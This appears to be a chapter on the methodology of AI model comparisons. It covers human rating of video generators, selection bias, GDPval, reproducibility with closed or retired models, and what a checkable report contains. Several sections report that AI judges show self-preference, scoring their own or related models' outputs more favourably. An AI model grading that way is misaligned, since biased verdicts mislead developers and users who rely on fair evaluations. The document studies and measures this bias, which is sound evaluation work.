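Meta took several of these precautions in October 2024, when it introduced a 30-billion-parameter video generator. *Movie Gen* (2024) reports that existing automatic measures of video quality did not match human judgement, so Meta relied on human raters. It wrote 1,003 prompts about people, animals, scenery, physics and unusual subjects, such as a golden dragon walking like a model on a stage.

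For each prompt, raters compared a video from Meta's model with one from a rival. Meta gave them detailed guidelines with examples and asked them to explain some of their choices. The majority of three votes decided each question about visual quality or how well the video matched the prompt. Questions about realness and aesthetics, which are more subjective, got six votes. The table shows the net win rates of Meta's model, where a negative number means the rival won more often.

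| Question | Runway Gen3 | Luma | OpenAI Sora | Kling 1.5 | *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 35.0 | 60.6 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Consistency | 33.1 | 42.1 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 4.1 |
| Motion naturalness | 19.3 | 29.3 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Motion completeness | −1.7 | 23.6 | 8.9 | −10.0 | 1.7 |
| Match with the prompt | 10.5 | 12.2 | 17.7 | −2.0 | 3.7 |
| Realness | 48.5 | 61.8 | 11.6 | 37.1 | 2.5 |
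| Aesthetics | 38.6 | 48.2 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 4.8 |

A net win rate of 35.0 means winning 67.5% of the comparisons and losing 32.5%, if there are no ties. The last column is the standard deviation of the net win rate, which Meta estimated by having raters repeat the same comparisons on 381 prompts four times. The paper's appendix swaps these values for the two motion questions. Meta treated a lead of more than 2*σ* as significant and anything within 1*σ* as a draw, so it claimed a clear win over Runway and a draw with Kling.

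Four repetitions give only a rough estimate of *σ*. If every decision on the 381 prompts had been a coin toss, the standard deviation would have been 5.1 points, the same as Meta's figure for overall quality. Either the raters were very inconsistent or Meta's estimate is too high. The estimate also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The paired formula from the first section covers both sources of error and gives a standard error of at most 3.2 points for 1,003 prompts. The 95% interval is then about 29 to 41 for Runway and −2 to 10 for Kling. Meta's conclusions hold for both rivals unless whole groups of raters differed in taste, a problem that more prompts would not fix.

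The number of votes also affects the size of a lead. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of preferring model A on every prompt. A single vote gives A a net win rate of 20 points, a majority vote of three gives it 29.6, and a majority vote of six gives it 36.5 if a 3–3 split counts as a tie. The number of votes matters less when raters agree about individual videos. The questions about realness and overall quality used different numbers of votes, so the results don't establish that Meta's lead over Kling was nearly ten times as large in realness as in overall quality.

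Meta's definitions also affected the comparison. Its "motion completeness" measured only how much motion a video contained, even if the motion was distorted, which favored Kling. "Overall quality" combined the questions about motion and consistency but left out realness and aesthetics, where Meta led by far more, so Meta's headline comparison with Kling was not its most flattering one. Meta also audited the ratings and corrected those it considered wrong, which risks bias if the auditors know which video is Meta's.

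### Sora's showcase videos

Meta could request videos from Runway, Luma and Kling and use them without picking the best. OpenAI had not yet released Sora, so Meta had to use the 158 videos on OpenAI's website, which OpenAI had probably picked as its best. To compensate, Meta generated five videos from the prompt for each Sora video and chose the best of the five by hand.

Whether five was the right number depends on how many OpenAI had tried. If the two models are equally good and raters always recognise the better video, Meta's best of five beats OpenAI's best of *m* with a probability of 5/(5 + *m*), and Meta's net win rate is

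(5 − *m*) / (5 + *m*)

With two equal models and perfect raters, Meta would lead by 67 points if OpenAI published its first attempt, tie if OpenAI also chose from five, and trail by 60 points if OpenAI chose from 20. Meta's actual lead of 8.2 points is what equal models would produce if OpenAI chose from about four. Raters make mistakes, which would shrink these numbers, but the number of attempts OpenAI chose from, *m*, is unknown and could easily matter more than any difference between the models.

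OpenAI had also chosen the prompts, presumably including ones that Sora handled well, and extra attempts by Meta do not correct for that. With only 158 prompts, the standard error is up to 7.9 points, so the 95% interval for Meta's lead runs from about −7 to 24. Meta called its lead a moderate win, but it used a *σ* from 381 prompts. The remedy was reasonable and Meta disclosed it, but the result is too uncertain to rank the two models. Meta could have shown how much its own selection mattered by also reporting the result with its first video for each prompt.

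### Matching the resolution

Meta's videos were 1920 × 1080 pixels, while Runway's and Luma's had about half as many pixels. Meta reduced the resolution of its videos to match each rival's. For the Sora comparison, it also trimmed the longer video in each pair to the length of the shorter one, keeping the middle.

Raters seem to care about resolution. StepFun's raters said it could often decide which model won, and StepFun gave it as one reason its 540-line videos lost to sharper commercial ones. Other testers have not always used the same resolution for every model. *VBench-2.0* (2025), which scores videos automatically, used 480-line videos from Sora and 720-line videos from Kling.

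Matching resolution prevents sharpness alone from deciding the vote and makes it harder to recognise a model. Meta gave up an advantage by doing so, which makes its leads over Runway and Luma more convincing. But shrinking a video can hide small defects, and shortening it can cut off the end of an action. Users who want a full-size video would also benefit from the sharpness that Meta removed. Developers can run the test with matched videos to compare how the models handle motion and content, and again with full-size videos to compare the products.

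### What rivals did with Meta's prompts

Meta published the prompts along with its model's unselected videos, so rivals could compare their own models with one they could not run. Google did this two months later for its video generator, Veo 2. Google reported that 59% of raters preferred Veo 2 and 27% preferred Sora Turbo, which OpenAI had just released (Meyer, 2024, *Google DeepMind's new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI's Sora*). It reported similar wins over Meta's model and one from Minimax, but slightly under 50% preferred Veo 2 to Kling 1.5. The Decoder's *Google's Veo 2 outperforms OpenAI's Sora Turbo* adds that Google used all 1,003 prompts and showed raters eight-second clips at 720p.

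StepFun found that its model did almost exactly as well as Meta's, with 485 wins, 315 ties and 489 losses. The total exceeds the benchmark's 1,003 prompts because StepFun counted some prompts in several categories. In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported on its product page that raters who saw videos for the same prompts preferred Veo 3.1 overall.

Google and StepFun did not write the prompts, so their reuse of the benchmark counts in its favour. Their comparisons are still not neutral, because each company ran the ratings for its own model. By October 2025, the prompts had also been public for a year, long enough for any developer to tune a model on them.

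### GDPval

A model sometimes loses on its developers' own tests. All three of StepFun's raters preferred another commercial model to StepFun's on its in-house prompts, by 69 to 44, 72 to 41 and 55 to 46. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) reports that raters clearly preferred Wan2.1-14B, a larger open model, on the developers' 40 prompts, even though the developers' model scored high on an automatic benchmark.

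The best-known case is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Many of the tasks involve spreadsheets, slides, images or video. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based them on their own work, and at least three people reviewed each task. OpenAI published 220 and used them for its first results.

Experts from the relevant occupation compared each model's unlabeled work with a human professional's, also unlabeled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, which gave nine comparisons per model for each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The experts rated 47.6% of Claude's results as good as or better than the professional's. Claude did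 especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the content. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

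The settings also differed. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface so that it could use a new feature for creating files, and gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and extra software. This follows the standard of giving models equal opportunity rather than identical conditions. In a separate experiment, a prompt OpenAI wrote telling GPT-5 to check its work raised the model's win rate by 5 points. A similar prompt might have helped Claude too.

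Claude's first place is good evidence that OpenAI's control of the test did not guarantee a win for its own model. It does not prove that the test was neutral, because OpenAI chose the occupations and used its own models to screen tasks for errors, which could have reduced Claude's lead. The result is also weak evidence about other companies' tests, because a company can choose not to publish comparisons it loses.

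### Models as judges

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model to judge. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one judge chose a winner and the other called a tie. The grader agreed less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. But low agreement alone does not show that the grader favoured OpenAI's models, because a grader that was too harsh on them would also disagree with the experts.

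*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later used GDPval tasks with a Gemini model as the judge, hiding the names and balancing the order. In a check, three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. This suggests that a different judge would not have changed most verdicts, but the judges could still make the same mistakes.

Average agreement with people can also hide an error that affects only one competitor. *AxE* uses ByteDance's Doubao model as the judge, and one of the 20 video models is ByteDance's Seedance. The 87% agreement with human annotators would not reveal a small bias towards Seedance.

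*IsoVRBench* (2026) shows how to look for such errors by comparing human and automatic win rates for each video generator. The automatic judge VideoReward gave Kling a win rate 6.3 points higher than human judges did, and Sora a win rate 14.0 points lower. It overrated both generators whose videos were in its training data, including Kling, and underrated the two whose videos were not, including Sora, but four generators are too few to establish a cause. A second judge, built for the same study, overrated Kling by 16.6 points.

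### Evidence for and against self-preference

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found self-preference in models' judgements of text. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 favoured its own responses more than people did. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs and those of related models, even after the researchers used human ratings to account for quality.

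A model's bias as a grader can also extend to other models from the same company. *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write mathematics and programming questions for one another and grade one another's answers. The scores OpenAI's models gave each other were 9 points higher than the scores given between companies (*p* < 0.05). This is evidence of favouritism only to the extent that other companies' models did not also rate OpenAI's answers more highly.

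The effect varies between models. In the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, grading accounted for most of Claude's advantage on its own benchmark but very little of GPT-4.1's.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself

Foster and colleagues' own benchmark, LALA, has 236 text-only questions by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one question, a speaker wants to tell a long backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man." A complete answer has to explain that the reply could mean either "tell me" or "leave it out". Six experts graded 17 models' answers from 0 to 2, using ideal answers as a guide. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the models' answers to reworded versions of the questions. The table gives the top five models' scores as percentages of the maximum.

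| Model | Human graders | Sol as grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3 | 62.0 | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 52.9 | −11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9 | 56.0 | −3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1 | 41.6 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 | 38.1 | −11.0 |

Gemini scored 4.5 points higher than Sol under human grading, but 3.1 points lower when Sol was the grader. Sol graded more strictly than people did, but its own score fell by much less than those of the other four models, which is consistent with self-preference.

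Foster and colleagues are right not to treat the reversal as proof. The human graders and Sol marked different answers, so Sol may have handled the reworded questions better. Each answer also had only one human score. For two other pairs of models, the 95% intervals around the human-scored gaps extend about 5 points either way. If the interval here is similar, Gemini's 4.5-point lead could be due to chance, and there may be no real difference between the two models.

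A judge can also misrank a model for reasons unrelated to self-preference. A third judge, Alibaba's small Qwen3 14B, ranked OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B second, while people and Sol both ranked it eleventh. In one case, Qwen gave full marks to a GPT-OSS answer that explained a joke by referring to a vinyl record that wasn't in the question.

Sol's ranking was otherwise very close to the human one, matching it on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs, so any self-preference was too small to change most of the ranking. But when developers announce a win over a commercial rival, the two models often have similar scores, and a bias of a few points can decide the result.

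To measure self-preference, testers need people and the model judge to grade the same answers. If *J* is the judge's average score for a model and *H* the human one, then

self-preference = (*J*_own − *H*_own) − (*J*_rival − *H*_rival)

Subtracting the rival's difference removes the judge's general strictness. For Sol and Gemini, the result is −3.9 + 11.5 = 7.6 points, but this mixes the graders' preferences with differences between the two sets of answers. Even with the same answers, a positive result could mean that the judge gives more credit than people do for something its own model does well, which would still bias a comparison.

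Testers should also hide the models' names. LALA's human graders could see them, and the record labels given to Sol included them. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven models score the same answers with and without the author's name. The name made a significant difference in one of 18 pairings of judge and author on factual questions, which is about what chance would produce, and in two of 18 on political and preference questions. With only 58 questions, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and hiding the names takes almost no effort.

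## Reproducing a comparison with a closed model

Even if developers hide the models' names and grade carefully, outsiders have to trust the result unless they can redo some of the work. There are three ways to redo it, though researchers use the terms for them inconsistently. Repeating a run means that the same team sends the same items to the same models again. Reproducing a result means that another team uses the original items, prompts, settings and grading code and checks whether it gets about the same scores. Replicating a finding means that a team collects new items of the same kind and checks whether the same model still leads.

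A successful reproduction rules out most mistakes in running and grading the test, but not bias in the choice of items. Replication, which uses new items, can reveal that bias, especially if someone else chooses them. All three checks require the version of the rival model that the developers tested. With a newer version, a team can learn which model is better now, but not whether the original claim was right.

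A replication can produce a quite different result from the original without contradicting it. In the 200-item example from the first section, the developers' model led by 10 points, with a paired standard error of 3.1. If a second team uses 200 new items, the difference between the two leads has a standard error of 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points, so the second lead could be as small as 2 points by chance. A reproduction should come much closer to the original lead because it uses the same items.

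### Random variation between identical requests

A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable one, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they don't. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, explains that the order in which a server's processors do their calculations depends on the hardware and on how many requests they are handling together. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. One changed token early in a long answer can alter everything after it, as *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) points out. That study ran Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service, whose interface had no setting for a seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. Other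 models do not accept temperature 0. For example, users cannot set GPT-5's temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. Scores vary less than outputs because a change in wording often doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on a memory system for text-only agents, reports six runs with GPT-4o mini on 1,540 questions at temperature 0. The highest and lowest totals differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points, and some of that variation may have come from the automatic judge.

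Six draws from a bell curve span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation between these runs was roughly 0.33 points. Two runs should then differ by less than about 0.9 points 95% of the time. A reproduction that differed by 3 points would suggest that the model or the setup had changed. On a 200-item benchmark with the same kind of variation, the 95% margin would be about 2.5 points. The total score can stay stable while many individual answers change, because the changes cancel out. If the questions vary independently, two of these runs would disagree on about 50 of the 1,540 questions.

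*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in the probabilities and found similar levels in different models. It concludes that differences in benchmark scores are more likely to come from the models' own probabilities or the length of their answers. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain a 10-point lead, though it can easily account for a one-point lead.

### Changes behind the same name

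A rival can also change between two tests while keeping its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects users but that the provider does not disclose with a named version and a date. The provider may leave the weights alone but change the hidden instructions it adds to each request, the safety filter, or the rules for choosing which model handles a request. Its servers may also resize or crop images before the model processes them, and a tester cannot see whether that step has changed.

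Some model names are aliases that the developer moves from one snapshot to the next. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. It documented them, but a paper that gives only this name does not identify which release it tested.

Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about the public documents and interfaces of nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

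| What the company offers | Companies, of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Documentation of snapshots that users can select | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the one in its published evaluation | 0 |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |

One person did the scoring and a co-author then checked the evidence, so a few borderline counts might change. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so the zero does not reflect a technical limit.

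These counts cover disclosure, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change. For more than four months, the team sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

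They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. The endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, compared with 1.1 at the other providers. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. A closed model therefore probably stays the same during the few weeks a comparison takes. Open weights guarantee that a model stays the same only when testers run it themselves.

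No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where the provider reveals probabilities. Providers did so for 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a way to detect changes to a model from its answers alone. Testers look for short prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because a small change to the model will shift that split. The team easily found such prompts on most of the 131 endpoints they tried. Developers could publish a few of these prompts with the rival's answers from the day of the test, so that others could later check whether the rival model had changed.

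Such a check would also help during the original test. The same paper mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If accuracy on the affected requests had been 20 percentage points lower, Claude would have scored about 3 points lower on a benchmark run at the peak.

### Retired rivals

GPT-4V, the rival in the first PathChat comparison, is no longer available through the ordinary interfaces. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down both preview models with vision on December 6, 2024, ten months after the PathChat team tested GPT-4V. A developer whose app relied on one of them posted the resulting error message on OpenAI's forum in *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?*.

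Microsoft served its own copy of GPT-4V on Azure. It announced in *model retirements* that it would automatically upgrade that copy to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so a script written for GPT-4V could have kept running while calling a different model. Microsoft later set a retirement date of November 11, 2025 for the replacement too.

Other rivals in the comparisons described so far are going the same way.

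| Rival | Compared with or tested in | OpenAI's shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | PathChat | December 6, 2024 |
| Sora 2 | Tests of video reasoning | September 24, 2026 |
| o1 | Seed1.5-VL | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | DALPHIN | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, last two snapshots | PathChat+, Seed1.5-VL | January 14, 2027 |

The GPT-5 snapshot will have lasted 16 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It announced the shutdown of the last GPT-4o snapshots three months in advance. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few teams checking someone else's benchmark are likely to pay for it.

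### Terms of use and private images

An outsider may also lack permission to run the test. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their models for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses as restrictions on benchmarking because a company could apply them that way. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and benchmarking was reportedly among Anthropic's concerns.

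Developers who compare their own model with a rival's are competitors, so these clauses affect them more than universities. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, possibly limited to non-commercial work. It might not cover a comparison in a company's product announcement, but it would protect researchers who want to reproduce that comparison.

Nobody outside the hospital can reproduce the results on PathChat's 53 private items without its cooperation, but another hospital can try to replicate them by asking the same kind of question about its own slides.

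### How often reports give enough information

Only eight of the 40 technical reports that Türkoğlu examined reran every rival under one setup. Twenty-two copied at least some rival scores, and another 11 were coded as having no clear statement about whether they had copied any. At least five of the 40 describe multimodal models (Kosmos-2.5, Aria, Emu3, Moshi and Phi-4-multimodal), and none of those five reran every rival.

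Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random, by year, from 64 eligible ones linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's *transformers*, a widely used software library. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each coded every report and had to support each value with an exact quotation. A program confirmed that the quotations existed, and Grok 4.7 settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two coders was 0.77 for rerunning rivals, 0.73 for copied scores and 0.75 for third-party evaluation.

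That is good agreement, but no person has checked the coding, and models may misread a passage in the same way. The sample also leaves out closed models and the 80 architectures in the library with no linked paper, which are probably the worst documented. The counts are a reasonable guide to reports on open-weight language models, but five reports are too few to say much about multimodal models.

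*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) studied individual scores instead of reports. It combined 101,955 published results for 5,816 language models in one database and checked each for a minimal record of how the tester ran the model. For ordinary benchmarks, this record has only two fields, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Of 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, 4,975 (98%) lacked at least one of the two. Across the whole database, the figure was 96.5%. The database had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In these pairs, the developers' entries filled none of the basic fields, and the third parties' entries filled 16.6% on average.

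The 98% probably overstates how often testers failed to report their settings. The team's software gathers results from leaderboards, testing toolkits and contributors, and a setting given in the original report may not reach the database. GPT-5 users can't set the temperature, yet an empty field still counts as missing. The database also doesn't include every result, and it covers only language models. But the two fields are a minimal requirement. A result could have both and still omit the prompt, and an image benchmark would need many more fields.

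In 94 of the database's 181 cases where several organisations had published a score for the same model, benchmark and metric, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models. Some other discrepancies may be matching errors, because the software matched only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly in a sample of 200. Readers can't tell which scores are comparable unless testers give exact names and settings.

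### What a checkable report contains

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, recommend keeping an "evidence package" with enough detail for others to reproduce each score. Among other things, it would record whether the score came from the text a model wrote or from the probabilities it gave to the answer options, since the same model can score differently under the two methods. For a comparison with a closed model, the package should contain:

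- The rival's exact snapshot, the service that provided it and the date of every run. Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may refuse different questions on the two services.
- The complete prompts, including any wording written for one model, with the temperature, answer limit, reasoning mode and number of attempts. If the interface did not allow a setting, the report should mention this.
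- The size and format of each image as sent. For video, readers need the resolution, the frame rate and the maximum number of frames.
- Every raw answer, including refusals, error messages and failed attempts.
- The code that extracted and graded the answers. If a model did the grading, its snapshot, prompt and verdicts belong here too.
- Each model's score on each item, with labels for items that share an image or document.

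ByteDance's notes on Seed1.5-VL cover several of these points. Developers should also mark every score they copied, as Türkoğlu recommends. Most of this material already exists when a test ends, so developers mainly need to prepare it for release.

### What shared toolkits can standardise

Using a public toolkit settles many details of the comparison. In VLMEvalKit, maintained by Duan and colleagues, every benchmark is a file with one item per line, and every model has the same basic interface, which takes text and images and returns an answer. If a multiple-choice answer does not exactly match an option, the toolkit can use a language model to match it to one, so models lose fewer points for unusual formatting.

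The toolkit can also rotate the answer options. It asks a four-option question four times, with every option in a new position each time, and gives the model credit only if all four answers are correct. A model that always chooses "A" scores zero, and one that guesses independently each time gets credit for an average of one question in 256 instead of one in four.

LMMs-Eval, a toolkit by Zhang and colleagues, brings more than 50 tasks into one system. Its smaller "Lite" set is designed to give results close to the full version's, and it makes retesting a commercial rival cheaper.

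Two teams using the same toolkit may still prompt a model differently. VLMEvalKit lets a model's developers supply their own prompt for each benchmark, which gives every model a chance to do well. Readers therefore need to know whether the developers' model had a custom prompt while the rival had the default. Even small differences in score can change a model's rank. On the toolkit's general leaderboard in February 2025, only 2.5 points separated first place from tenth.

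No toolkit can control what happens on the model owner's servers, and some toolkits also depend on closed models. VLMEvalKit uses GPT-4 to grade MMVet, a set of open-ended questions about images. OpenAI scheduled the last snapshot of the original GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Anyone who reruns MMVet after that shutdown needs a different model to grade the answers, even if both compared models are still available.

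### Using stored answers after a rival is gone

If developers have published every answer, outsiders can still check much of the comparison after the rival model is retired. They can correct a wrong reference answer and grade both models again, count refusals separately, try another judge, or leave out a disputed group of items. They can also test new models on the same items and compare them with the old rival. For generated video, the outputs are the evidence, so it helped that Meta released Movie Gen videos that had not been cherry-picked.

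If item-level scores had been published for the 28 image-only questions that GPT-4V answered, readers could still calculate a confidence interval for PathChat's lead on them, even though GPT-4V is no longer available.

Stored answers cannot show how the rival would have responded to a better prompt, a missing image or another patient's X-ray. Developers should therefore run these controls while the rival is still available and publish those answers too.

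Outsiders also have to trust that the stored answers are genuine, but while the snapshot is still running, they can resend a random sample of the items and compare the results. With as much variation as in *MemCode*, one or two of 50 answers would change between right and wrong by chance, so ten changes would need an explanation.

### Letting an outsider run a private test

Developers can have a private benchmark checked without publishing it. They would freeze the items, reference answers and grading code, and publish a hash of each file. An independent laboratory would then receive the files under a confidentiality agreement and run both models, using its own account for the commercial rival. It could publish each model's result on each numbered item, including refusals, without revealing the questions. It could also have experts check a sample of the reference answers.

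If the images cannot leave a hospital, the laboratory can send its software there and receive only the scores. This works well for open-weight models and the developers' own model, which can run on the hospital's computers. A closed rival normally runs on its owner's servers or a cloud provider's, so the hospital needs a contract that allows it to send the images. The PathChat team apparently found a way to use closed models on the hospital's images by 2025, when commercial models answered all 53 of the hospital's items.

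The agreement should let the laboratory publish its results whoever wins. Otherwise the developers could commission several checks and release only the favourable ones.
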